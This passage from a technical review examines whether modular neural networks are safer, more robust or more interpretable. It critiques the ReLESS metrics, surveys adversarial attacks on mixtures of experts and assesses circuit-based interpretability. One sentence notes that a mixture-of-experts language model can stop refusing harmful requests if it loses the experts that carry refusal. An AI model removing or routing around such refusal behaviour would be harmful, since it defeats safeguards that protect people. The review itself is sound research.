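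Even the DBPedia result varies widely between modules. When Lee and colleagues tested each module alone as a yes-or-no classifier, the best disagreed with the original model on 1.65% of close cases, one of the middling ones on 6.75%, and the worst on 50.72%. In the composed model, the other 13 modules can make up for some of the worst module's errors, which is how the overall figure stays at 5.21%. That correction is lost when the module is used alone, and using modules alone is much of the reason for making them. If its class were "pedestrian" or "request for help with a weapon", an engineer who used it as a warning system would have a detector that disagrees with the original on about half of close cases.

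The contract wouldn't prevent this in the composed model either. If the close cases are spread evenly over 14 classes, each class accounts for 7.1% of them. A composed model could change its answer on every close case in one class, leave the other 13 classes untouched, and still pass, because 7.1% disagreement is within the 10% limit. Such uneven effects do occur between models of nearly equal accuracy. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), models that predicted violent reoffending gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. A contract for a safety-critical classifier would need a separate limit for each class, and one much stricter than 10% for classes where a mistake can injure someone.

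## What did the study that tested refactoring as a safety measure find?

Jia and colleagues scored networks on accuracy, run time, robustness and interpretability before and after refactoring, and concluded that modularity seems to make a system safer. They presented this work, called ReLESS, at a 2024 workshop on AI safety and describe the experiments as preliminary. Their conclusion depends mainly on a large rise in the robustness scores, but those scores are probably losses, in which case the rise would mean that robustness got worse.

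### Four measures and one score

ReLESS combines accuracy with three other measures that Jia and colleagues consider part of safety:

accuracy = correct answers / all answers

run-time improvement = (old time − new time) / old time

robustness improvement = average of 1 − (new loss − old loss) / old loss

interpretability = average loss of an explainable model

For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the right answer, and it grows as p falls. The robustness formula simplifies to 2 − (new loss / old loss), so a network scores 1 if its loss hasn't changed, 1.5 if its loss has halved and 0 if its loss has doubled. The explainable model in the last line is one that people can follow, but Jia and colleagues don't say what kind they used.

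They then multiply each of the four measures by a weight that the user chooses and add the results. A refactoring counts as preserving behaviour if the total is below some threshold, so lower totals are better. As printed, this formula favours worse networks, because higher values are better for the first three measures. Suppose all the weights are 1 and two refactored networks both have an interpretability loss of 0.5. One has an accuracy of 0.95 and the same speed and robustness as the original, so it scores 0.95 + 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.45. The other has an accuracy of 0.40, takes twice as long and has twice the loss, so it scores 0.40 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.10, which counts as better.

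Changing the signs of the first three terms would fix this, but none of the four terms would compare the new network's answers with the old network's. Jia and colleagues say the two sets of answers should overlap as much as possible, but they set no minimum. A network could give many answers that differ from the old network's and still pass if it was fast enough.

The study reports the separate measures but never calculates the combined score for a real network. It leaves the choice of weights and thresholds to future work.

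### Results on digits

| Measure | Digits, original | Digits, refactored | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, refactored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9491 | 0.9490 | 0.7948 | below 0.5 |
| Run time (seconds) | 4.2 | 419.3 | 163.7 | 174 |
| "Robustness" | 0.1744 | 2.2220 | 0.9453 | 10.0754 |
| Interpretability (as an accuracy) | 0.7882 | 0.8651 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that modularity appears "not only to be harmless but also beneficial to system safety", because it maintains accuracy and improves robustness. They add that complex systems like the ImageNet classifiers need more work to avoid losing accuracy, particularly in safety-critical tasks.

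The claim about accuracy is based on a favourable case. Jia and colleagues used Pan and Rajan's method to split the digit networks, and their two accuracies are exactly those that Pan and Rajan had published for their smallest digit network. A new network trained from random weights would be unlikely to match both figures to the last digit, so this is probably the same network or the same result. Jia and colleagues say they used networks with one to four layers, but they give only one set of figures. The average loss across Pan and Rajan's four digit networks was 0.94 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the smallest.

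The refactored digit network also took about 100 times as long to run. (Jia and colleagues write 168 times, which doesn't match their table.) Ten modules that are no larger than the original should need at most about ten times as much arithmetic, so most of the slowdown must have another cause, perhaps inefficient code or time spent making the modules. Better engineering might remove it. But ReLESS includes a timely response in its definition of safety, and on that measure the digit network scores −98.8, where zero means no change. Jia and colleagues leave this result out when they conclude that modularity benefits safety.

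The gain in interpretability is easier to accept, but the evidence for it is indirect. The formula compares the explainable model's answers with the correct labels rather than with the network's answers, so it measures how well a simple model reads digits, not how well it describes the network. If Jia and colleagues tested each simple model and its network on the same images, the two could have agreed on 74% to 84% of them for the original network and 81% to 92% for the refactored one. These ranges overlap, so the simple model may describe the refactored network no better than its counterpart described the original.

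### What the robustness figures probably are

The figures labelled "robustness" in the table can't be the robustness improvement that Jia and colleagues define. Their formula is 2 − (new loss / old loss), which can't exceed 2 because a loss is never negative, but the table gives 2.2220 and 10.0754 for the refactored networks. The formula also compares two networks, so an original network could only be compared with itself. That would give exactly 1, but the table gives 0.1744 and 0.9453 for the original networks.

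They look much more like plain losses. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and the refactored digit network's 2.2220 is close to that. The original's 0.1744 is the loss of a network that gives the right digit a probability of about 84% every time, which is believable for a network that is right 95% of the time. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, guessing gives a loss of 6.91. A loss of 10.0754 is worse than guessing, which can happen if a network is often confident and wrong.

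If these are losses, both refactored networks became less robust. With the averages put in, the formula gives a robustness improvement of about −10.7 for digits and −8.7 for ImageNet. Jia and colleagues don't say what the figures measure, so this is an inference, but it is hard to think of another reading that fits both the formula and the numbers.

Even so, a higher loss doesn't prove that the refactored digit network is fragile. A network that always assigns a probability of 11% to the right digit and slightly less than 10% to each of the others never makes a mistake, yet its loss is 2.21. The composed model might be similar. Its ten modules each produce their own probability of "yes", these needn't add up to 1, and the loss depends on how they are converted into a single set of probabilities. This could explain why the network's loss is close to that of guessing even though its accuracy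 is 94.90%.

Jia and colleagues also don't make clear which images the losses come from. They say they judge robustness by the loss after adversarial training, and they stress the value of testing on images with added blur, frost or noise, but they don't say which of these they did for digits. A standard robustness test would give both networks the same altered images and compare how many each gets right. Without such a test, the study gives no good evidence that splitting the digit network made it more robust, and only weak evidence that splitting did harm.

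### What happened on ImageNet?

Jia and colleagues list four ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet50, VGG16 and GoogleNet) but again give one set of figures, without saying which network it is for or whether it is an average. They compare the refactored accuracy, "below 0.5", to a coin flip. But with 1,000 classes, guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so an accuracy below 0.5 could mean that the network still works fairly well or that it has stopped working.

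A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't make clear which refactoring Jia and colleagues applied. All four networks are convolutional, and Pan and Rajan's original method doesn't work on convolutional networks. Splitting the ImageNet model by class would have produced 1,000 modules, but the run time rose by only 6%. Jia and colleagues write that this model's performance stayed fairly consistent "after speedup", which suggests that they changed the code to make it run faster, although the model ran slightly slower.

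The "refactored" figures may instead come from an unchanged network tested on filtered images. That would explain why accuracy fell and the loss rose while the run time hardly changed. In either case, the network may never have had any modules, so the collapse in accuracy is poor evidence that splitting large networks is dangerous.

### Looking for a threshold on Hugging Face

ReLESS left open how much a refactored network may differ from the original. In *An Empirical Framework for Evaluating Semantic Preservation Using Hugging Face*, Jia, Raja and Khatchadourian (2025) looked for an answer in how people update real models. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish trained models. Each model has a change history and usually a model card, which describes the model and may include test results.

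The site had over 1.7 million models in May 2025. Jia and colleagues removed those with empty cards or no stated architecture, which left 751,964, and sampled 1,000 of them. After further filtering, they had 536 models with 4,297 reported results, which they extracted from the cards with GPT-5's help. They treated a model's behaviour as preserved if its reported results stayed the same from one version to the next.

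Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for preserved behaviour, and that a full definition would include decision boundaries and results for subgroups. One of their examples of preservation is a version of BERT whose model card listed an accuracy of 79.6% from January 2021 to January 2024, but the figure may have stayed the same only because nobody tested the model again.

The researchers also tried to identify refactorings by searching developers' descriptions of their changes for words such as "refactor" and "optimize". But 95.6% of the relevant descriptions just had the word "update", which developers also use when they fix bugs, and "refactor" appeared in only 0.1%. The results therefore provide little evidence about refactoring in particular, and the researchers didn't examine splitting networks into modules.

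At least one reported result changed for 89 of the 536 models (16.6%). Eight of the 11 models that classify text kept the same accuracy. Average accuracy in this group rose by 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 15.4. The interval is wide because there were few models and they varied a lot, so the data are compatible with no average change and also with a large one. Jia and colleagues take the fact that such intervals include zero as a sign that behaviour was preserved, but to show that, the whole interval would have to lie within a tolerance chosen beforehand. They also note that the study may have been too small to detect real changes.

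The researchers give several reasons why they couldn't set a general threshold. Hugging Face's limits on automated access kept the sample small, and many developers document their results poorly or inconsistently. Each model also has its own task, test data and measures, so a change of two points may be trivial for one and serious for another. For models that classify tables of data, the researchers had only one change in accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate an interval.

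The study plots a band of "acceptable" change for classification, at ±0.15 for accuracy. This band describes what most of the sampled models did and isn't a safety limit. A digit reader whose accuracy fell from 95% to 80% would make four times as many mistakes and still be inside the band.

One case study used a model trained on New York police stop-and-frisk records. Over several updates, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.8%, well within the band. But it became more likely to give a positive answer, and the share of its positive answers that were wrong rose from 18.1% to 22%.

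## Do modular networks withstand noise, attacks and unfamiliar inputs better?

On small artificial problems that divide into separate parts, modular networks cope better with noise inside the network and with new combinations of inputs. The evidence on deliberate attacks comes from mixtures of experts, whose advantage over ordinary networks is small and depends heavily on the training method. None of the experiments on class-wise modules described above compared how well a composed model and its original withstand attacks.

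### Three tests of robustness

The mildest test adds random noise, either to the input, like grain in a photograph, or inside the network, to the weights or the neurons' outputs. A second test lets an attacker choose the change, within a limit on its size. As Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, write it, the attacker looks for

max loss(f(x + z), y) over all changes z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

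where x is the image and y its correct label. The size ‖z‖ can be the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), the square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). A common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard for large networks, so experimenters search for a bad one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, and AutoAttack combines several stronger searches. Robust accuracy is the share of answers that are still correct after the attack.

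The third test uses inputs unlike the training data, such as frosted-over road signs or familiar objects in new combinations.

A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixels, and each pixel shifts by ε. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically changes by 28ε, since √784 = 28. An attacker who gives every shift the same sign changes the score by 784ε. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Robust CurveMoE* that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks may remain vulnerable to ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Frost on a road sign alters many pixels by far more than 8 levels, so it falls outside all of these limits.

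### Noise that makes networks modular

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a random curve that depended on just one input, so the simplest solution has four separate channels. Networks given ordinary training instead mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later.

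Qian and colleagues then added noise to each neuron's output h during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, the noise was equally strong at every level of activity, and the networks stayed mixed. The networks separated into four channels with α = 1, where the noise resembles the Poisson-like firing of real neurons, and with α = 2.

Noise proportional to each neuron's output favors separate channels because a mixed network relies on cancellation. For example, two neurons that respond to the second input might contribute +10 and −10 to the first output, which shouldn't depend on that input. Without noise, they sum to zero. If each neuron is off by about 10% of its own output, the sum is typically off by 1.4. A network with separate channels avoids this error because it has nothing to cancel. Noise of a fixed strength doesn't favor separate channels, because it acts like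 the standard penalty on large weights, which is the same whether or not the channels mix.

The noise itself turned out to be unnecessary. For α = 2, a penalty has much the same effect:

penalty = sum over all connections of (weight)² × (output of the sending neuron)²

Qian and colleagues trained networks with either this penalty or the standard one, and added noise only during testing. Once there was enough training data for modules to form, the networks trained with this penalty made smaller errors.

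This test favoured them because the penalty estimates the error that this noise causes. The advantage and the modules appeared together as the amount of data grew, so the modules probably contributed. But the penalty also rewards redundancy. If one neuron carries a signal of 12 through a weight of 1, the penalty is 144. If four neurons carry 3 each, it is 4 × 9 = 36, and their random errors partly cancel. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the channels and how much from spreading each signal over more neurons.

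The method also needs many examples. The number required for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, because the network has to learn which inputs don't matter for each output. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but reduced accuracy.

### New combinations of familiar inputs

For the test on unfamiliar inputs, Qian and colleagues built the modules into the network from the start. Each of two inputs had its own module, and later layers combined the results. The task was to learn a bell-shaped hill:

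f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²) / 2σ²)

The two inputs had the same sign in every training point and opposite signs in the test points. The modular network's error was almost the same on both sets. A fully connected network with the same number of neurons did much worse on the test points. Each module in the modular network had learned the square of its input, up to a scale and a constant, so the later layers could combine any two values correctly.

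The training points covered the full range of each input, so the test points were only new pairings of familiar values. The network's structure also matched the task exactly, since the formula depends on a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. Photographs of digits don't divide into separate inputs like this, because what one pixel means depends on the pixels around it.

Even here, two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different function, which fitted the training points equally well but had a ridge across the untested region. Qian and colleagues left the five highest and five lowest errors out of each average, so the averages don't reflect these failures. In a safety-critical system, these failures would matter more than the average because they can't be detected from the training error.

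### Modules or spare neurons?

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) also found that some modular networks tolerate noise well, but their results suggest that this tolerance comes from redundancy. They built chains of modules for memory tasks. In one task, the network reads a stream of bits and reports whether the number of ones among the last n bits is odd or even, for every n up to 40. The network gets another copy of the first module for each new value of n. They then disturbed the connections between modules at random.

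Networks with larger modules kept more of their accuracy, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to the extra redundancy. Every network in the study was modular, so the results can't show whether modular networks do better than others. The test may also exaggerate the effect of module size, because it spread a disturbance of fixed total size over all the connections between two modules. Modules of 20 neurons have 400 such connections and modules of 80 have 6,400, so each connection between the larger modules changed by about a quarter as much.

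Larger modules were also less efficient. When the researchers trained the connections directly, the number of trained weights grew with the square of the module size, and the more robust networks solved less per trained weight. Training a small second network to generate the connections, much as a short genome specifies a large brain, reduced this trade-off between robustness and efficiency but did not eliminate it. This method, the "genomic bottleneck" of the title, also made the networks with smaller modules more robust.

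Neither study made a fair comparison, which would match the modular and non-modular networks for size and for how widely each spreads its signals. Redundancy could therefore explain all of the effect that Hamidi and colleagues found and part of the gain that Qian and colleagues found. Spare neurons also help mainly when errors are random and independent, so they offer less protection against a fault that every copy shares.

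### Why experts might resist attacks

Puigcerver and colleagues studied whether a mixture of experts is less sensitive to attack than a dense network, in which every input uses all the weights. They measured sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input.

Suppose some inputs vary only in x₁ and others only in x₂. A single linear model that handles both kinds might compute 3x₁ + 3x₂, whose output can change by up to √18, or about 4.2, per unit change in input. An expert that receives only the first kind can compute 3x₁, whose output changes by at most 3. In general, if the inputs fall into E groups that vary in perpendicular directions, each group has its own expert, and the experts are equally steep, then each expert's Lipschitz constant (its maximum change in output per unit change in input) is 1/√E times the single model's.

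The proof assumes linear experts and a fixed assignment of inputs to experts, so the attacker can't influence the router. The advantage also depends on the data. If two groups are mirror images of each other with the same correct answers, the single model learns to output zero for both, which makes it less sensitive than the experts.

A router that responds to the input adds another weakness. For two experts that the router weights equally, the extra sensitivity is

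¼ × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are the router's weights for them. The attacker gains most where the router is undecided and the experts disagree. So the difference between modules that decomposition aims for can make a mixture fragile, while experts that largely duplicate each other are safer.

Puigcerver and colleagues compared a vision transformer on ImageNet with a mixture-of-experts version that had 32 experts in every second block and used two at a time. The mixture made fewer errors over a wide range of attack strengths, with and without adversarial training. But it also made fewer errors without any attack (17.8% compared with 19.3%), and it needed about 39% more computation per image, although the paper describes the amounts as the same. A dense model that roughly matched the mixture needed even more computation, so the mixture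 was still more efficient.

The attacks often changed which experts the router chose. In the first layer with experts, PGD changed up to about a fifth of the choices and a stronger version changed about half, yet the mixture still outperformed the dense model. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs, which again suggests redundancy. In models trained on ImageNet, using more than two experts made almost no difference to robustness, whereas under the 1/√E rule quadrupling the number of experts would halve the sensitivity. On unfamiliar inputs, they cite earlier work by Allingham and colleagues, in which mixtures handled naturally corrupted images better than dense models did.

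### Training the router and experts together

In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave each layer of a convolutional network two experts, each using half of the layer's channels. After standard adversarial training, this mixture was less robust than an ordinary network the size of a single expert pathway.

An attacker can either change which expert the router chooses or make the chosen expert give a wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues made only the router robust, 76% of attacks failed to change its choices, but more than half of those still produced a wrong answer. When they then made the experts robust, the router's choices became easier to change. Their solution, AdvMoE, alternates between updating the router and updating the experts, each against fresh attacks while the other stays fixed.

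The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full size | 50.13% | 44.72% |
| Ordinary, size of one pathway | 48.12% | 42.24% |
| Mixture, standard adversarial training | 45.57% | 40.42% |
| Mixture, AdvMoE | 51.83% | 45.13% |

AdvMoE fixes the training problem, but its lead over the full-size ordinary network is small. In all four combinations of network and images that Chen and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, the lead was under one percentage point. In a few other combinations, the full-size network did better even under PGD. The mixture's main benefit is that it needs less than half the computation per image.

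### What stronger attacks reveal

Newer results give more reason to distrust favourable robustness scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked a mixture of four ResNet-18 experts trained only on unaltered images. Accuracy was 52.54% under PGD against the whole model and 14.25% under AutoAttack. When they aimed PGD at the experts alone and showed the resulting images to the whole model, accuracy was only 3.11%. An attacker of the whole model could use those same images, so the model's true robust accuracy is at most 3.11%.

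Zhang and colleagues concluded that the experts are much more vulnerable to attack than the router. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) suggests that this gap is partly due to the use of weak attacks on routers. A standard attack on a video model's router left accuracy above 42%, and an attack designed for such models lowered it by almost 20 more points.

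Zhang and colleagues also found that standard adversarial training works badly partly because, under attack, the router may switch to an expert that training has neglected. They therefore trained the router's second-choice expert to give similar outputs on original and altered images, which raised robust accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09%. That is about 17 points above Chen and colleagues' best ResNet-18 result on the same images with the same attack limit. Since PGD had greatly overestimated the robustness of their first model, the size of this gain needs confirming with stronger attacks.

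*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also found that mixtures helped mainly when combined with adversarial training. Some single experts resisted attacks better than the complete mixture, beating the ordinary network by up to 7.5 points. These experts came from networks whose routers had sent nearly all images to a few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that this concentrated training made those few robust, which would mean that the robustness came from a failure to divide the work.

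Zhang and Wang tried to make specialisation useful by building a mixture with separate experts for unaltered images and for each of the three kinds of attack. On 100 ImageNet classes, it classified 39.65% of images correctly under all three kinds, compared with 37.52% for the best rival. They had to limit how specialised the experts could be, because specialisation that improved accuracy on the standard test also made the mixture easier to fool with a better-aimed attack. Loosening the limit raised accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack from 41.96% to 47.53%, but lowered it from 38.18% to 15.67% under an ℓ∞ attack that steered images to the expert for ℓ1 changes and fooled that expert.

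A language model that relies on a few experts to refuse harmful requests can stop refusing them if it loses those experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tries to fix this weakness.

### Can a robust part protect the whole network?

If one robust module could protect the modules after it, engineers would have less to train and check. Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theorem about when this happens. They call the first j layers semirobust if some map G from those layers' output to the label satisfies

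average over inputs of [worst case of y × G(output for the altered input)] ≥ γ

With labels of +1 and −1, the product is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The theorem states that if the early layers are semirobust, the remaining layers are too, provided that every later layer meets two conditions under attack:

1. Within each class, its output shares at least a set amount of information with the output of the layer before.
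2. There is a constant U that is at least as large as the average of p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)), and the layer's agreement with the label is higher than the previous layer's by at least 1 + U. Here a and b are the two layers' outputs within a class, and the ratio compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

The second condition requires agreement to rise by at least 2 at every layer, because the average ratio can't be less than 1. If the maps return +1 or −1, agreement can only range from −1 to 1, so no layer that follows a semirobust one with a positive γ can achieve that rise. Maps that return unlimited scores could meet the condition, but then the condition amounts to assuming that each later layer does better under attack than the one before, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

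Craig and colleagues replaced the last layers of adversarially trained networks with layers from ordinary training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 39.45% to 32.12% with four ordinary layers and to 16.6% with 12. For a wider network on 100 classes, 12 ordinary layers reduced it from 20.32% to 0.07%. Adversarially training only the replaced layers restored the original robustness in one to about eight passes over the data. The robust early layers made this retraining quick but did not protect the ordinary layers without it. The ordinary layers often shared as much information with their neighbours as the retrained ones did, though Craig and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not capture everything that matters.

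### Composed models under attack

Jia and colleagues' robustness figures are too unclear to show whether composed models resist attacks better. Lee and colleagues used altered inputs only to build their modules, not to test them.

A composed model that closely copies the original probably shares its weaknesses, but removing more weights could eliminate some weaknesses and create others. An attacker needs only to raise one wrong module's "yes" score above the right module's. A fair test would compute a new attack for each model, because images altered to fool the original may fail to fool the composed model only because they were computed for different weights. It would also aim some attacks at single modules, because PGD against the whole model gave a very inaccurate measure of the robustness of Zhang and colleagues' mixture. Craig and colleagues' results suggest testing again after each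 module is replaced, since a new module from ordinary training could undo much of the robustness a classifier gained from adversarial training.

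## Are modular networks easier to understand?

Modules might make a network easier to understand even if they don't make it more robust. The usual argument is that people can study each module separately. If the module for 5 shares nothing with the module for 8, someone investigating a misread 5 can ignore the module for 8. *NeurCAM* (2024), a paper on interpretable ways to group data, calls a model modular if a user can interpret a meaningful part of its decision-making independently of the rest. But it also requires that the model be sparse, with few nonzero weights, and that a person be able to work through a whole decision in their head.

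Separating a network into modules doesn't guarantee that people can understand each one, although the argument assumes it does. A module that keeps two-thirds of the weights in Pan and Rajan's smallest digit network still has about 26,000 weights, and reading all ten modules means reading more weights than the original network had. Knowing which module does a job still helps, just as a surgeon benefits from knowing which region of the brain a patient needs for speech, even if nobody can explain how that region produces speech.

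A separate module may not have an identifiable function. Rossigneux and Haroun cite experiments by Béna and Goodman in which structural separation alone was not enough to make the parts of a network specialise.

### How researchers measure interpretability

One measure of interpretability is the size of the smallest circuit that can do a given task. Researchers delete as much of the network as they can while keeping performance on the task above a chosen level, then count the remaining connections. A smaller circuit has fewer parts to study, but the count depends on the required performance, the quality of the deletion method, and whether deleted neurons output zero or their usual average. Even a small circuit may still be hard to understand.

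Researchers can remove a module to test whether it is necessary for a task such as recognising trucks. They can also run the module by itself, and if it still recognises trucks, it is sufficient for the task. Both tests locate an ability in the network but don't explain how the module carries it out.

A third kind of measure tests whether the texts that activate a part have something in common. In intruder detection, a judge sees several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. If the part responds to the word "it", the judge could score perfectly without knowing what the network does with that word.

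A more demanding test is to use an explanation to predict how the network will behave on new inputs, then check the prediction. Few studies do this, and few ask people outside the research team whether they understand a network better. In the work described below, the researchers judged the networks themselves or relied on counts, removal tests or a language model as a judge.

### Penalising long connections

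Brains are fairly modular, perhaps because long nerve fibres cost energy and space. Artificial networks have no such cost, since a neuron's position in its layer makes no difference to the output. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added one. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and made training penalise long connections:

length of a connection = A × sideways distance + distance between layers

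total loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over all connections of (length × |weight|)

They add a similar penalty for each neuron's constant. In one experiment, A was 2 and the layers were 0.5 apart. If we measure sideways distance as a share of the layer's width, a connection straight up to the next layer has length 0.5, and one that crosses the whole layer has length 2.5, so its penalty is five times as large for the same weight. With A at zero, the penalty favours small weights but no particular arrangement.

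Ordinary training changes weights gradually, so it can leave a neuron far from the neurons it is strongly connected to. Liu and colleagues therefore swap, from time to time, pairs of neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so the swap doesn't change the network's outputs.

This brain-inspired modular training worked well on formulas with an obvious structure. A network trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. In another network, trained to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), only one neuron remained active in one of the layers, and that neuron's output closely followed the quantity under the root.

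Accuracy fell slightly on classification tasks. For a network that reads digits, it fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which meant a third more errors. The loss on the three sets of formulas rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 11, though it was low to begin with.

On a less transparent task, the modules were easy to see but hard to understand individually. A network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three parallel modules. When Liu and colleagues removed one, accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. They compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but losing one of three voters who agree would not change the result. It seems more likely that each module only narrows down the answer and the network needs all three to settle it. In that case, a full account of one module would leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

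Liu and colleagues judged these networks mainly by looking at diagrams of their connections. The diagrams include every weight, but lines for small weights are too thin to see, so a network can look sparser than it is. Changing the starting weights by random amounts of about one millionth also produced a noticeably different network, although the general tree-like shape remained. Someone who had explained the first network would have to recheck much of that explanation for the second.

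These were all small problems, and a laptop could train a network on each in two hours or less. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends the method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, and adds ways to find the modules without relying on visual inspection.

### Penalising links between clusters

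Golechha and colleagues instead rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside groups of neurons, which were arbitrary and equal in size, usually four to a layer:

clusterability = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Because the weights are squared, a single link between groups with a weight of 2 counts as much as four links with a weight of 1. An ordinary image classifier divided into two groups scored about 0.6, barely better than the 0.5 expected from a random division. Trained with the reward, a small transformer that learned addition with remainders became completely clusterable and still solved the task.

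The revised study concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". An early version was titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, and a workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, had also concluded that modularity helps. Golechha later withdrew a newer version of the workshop paper.

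The researchers changed their conclusion because they found the same specialisation in ordinary networks. In a modular network that classified small photographs, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, further trained on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version had modules that specialised by type of question, and the modular version performed worse. For 80% of the examples given to a modular version of the language model GPT-2, no single module could give the right answer, a much higher share than in an ordinary version.

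Rossigneux and Haroun compared their own competing modules with a network clustered by the same method. They measured the mutual information between module and class, which is how much you can learn about an image's class from knowing which module is most active. With four modules, it ranges from 0 (nothing) to ln 4, or about 1.39. On 100 ImageNet classes, the clustered network scored 0.049, slightly more than an ordinary network's 0.036, but its most active module still gave almost no information about the class.

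In a removal test on similar networks, the clusters looked more specialised. Removing a cluster from the second of three layers lowered accuracy by 37.4 percentage points on the classes that mostly used it and by 15.5 points on the others, about twice the gap in an ordinary network. However, only two or three of the four clusters handled most of the classes, so the work was not evenly divided.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues used an automatic method to remove unnecessary connections from the image classifier, one class at a time. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more weights on average than those in the modular one. The reward directly discourages only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so the circuits must have shrunk mainly because training arranged the rest of the network differently. Smaller circuits take less work to find, but Golechha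 and colleagues didn't test whether people can explain them.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that modularity makes it easier to search for features. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that a layer can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so four separate groups of 16 neurons can represent far fewer directions in total than one group of 64. This limits what the modules could contain, but it doesn't show that the features a network learns are fewer or easier to recognise. It also leaves out any feature that spreads over several modules.

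### Networks in which most weights are zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code without dividing the network into groups. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has very few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

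The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average output. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

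The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and Gao and colleagues explain them all. One neuron early in the network detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

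Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then worked through them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The table shows how many connections link the parts they explained to the network as a whole.

| Task | Parts explained | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Close text with the right quotation mark | 4 | 41 |
| Close a simple or nested list | 6 | 283 |
| Remember what type of data a variable holds | 7 | 100 |

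The first circuit uses only nine of its 41 connections, so even these four parts may do other things on other text. The explanation of the list circuit also leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues expect this circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They are less confident about the circuit for variables, which they describe as only partially interpretable.

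The list circuit is nevertheless the best evidence that anyone understood one of these networks, because it led to a successful prediction. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, which gives an average of 0.2 over 10 words or symbols, compared with 0.1 for a simple list of the same length. But if the nested list is 40 words or symbols long, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should treat it as a simple list. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the complete model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also made the model fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

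### The price of sparse weights

When Gao and colleagues made a model sparser without changing its total size, its circuits became smaller, but it predicted code less well. A larger model could have smaller circuits for the same ability. When they enlarged the model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, which left fewer connections per neuron, both ability and interpretability improved.

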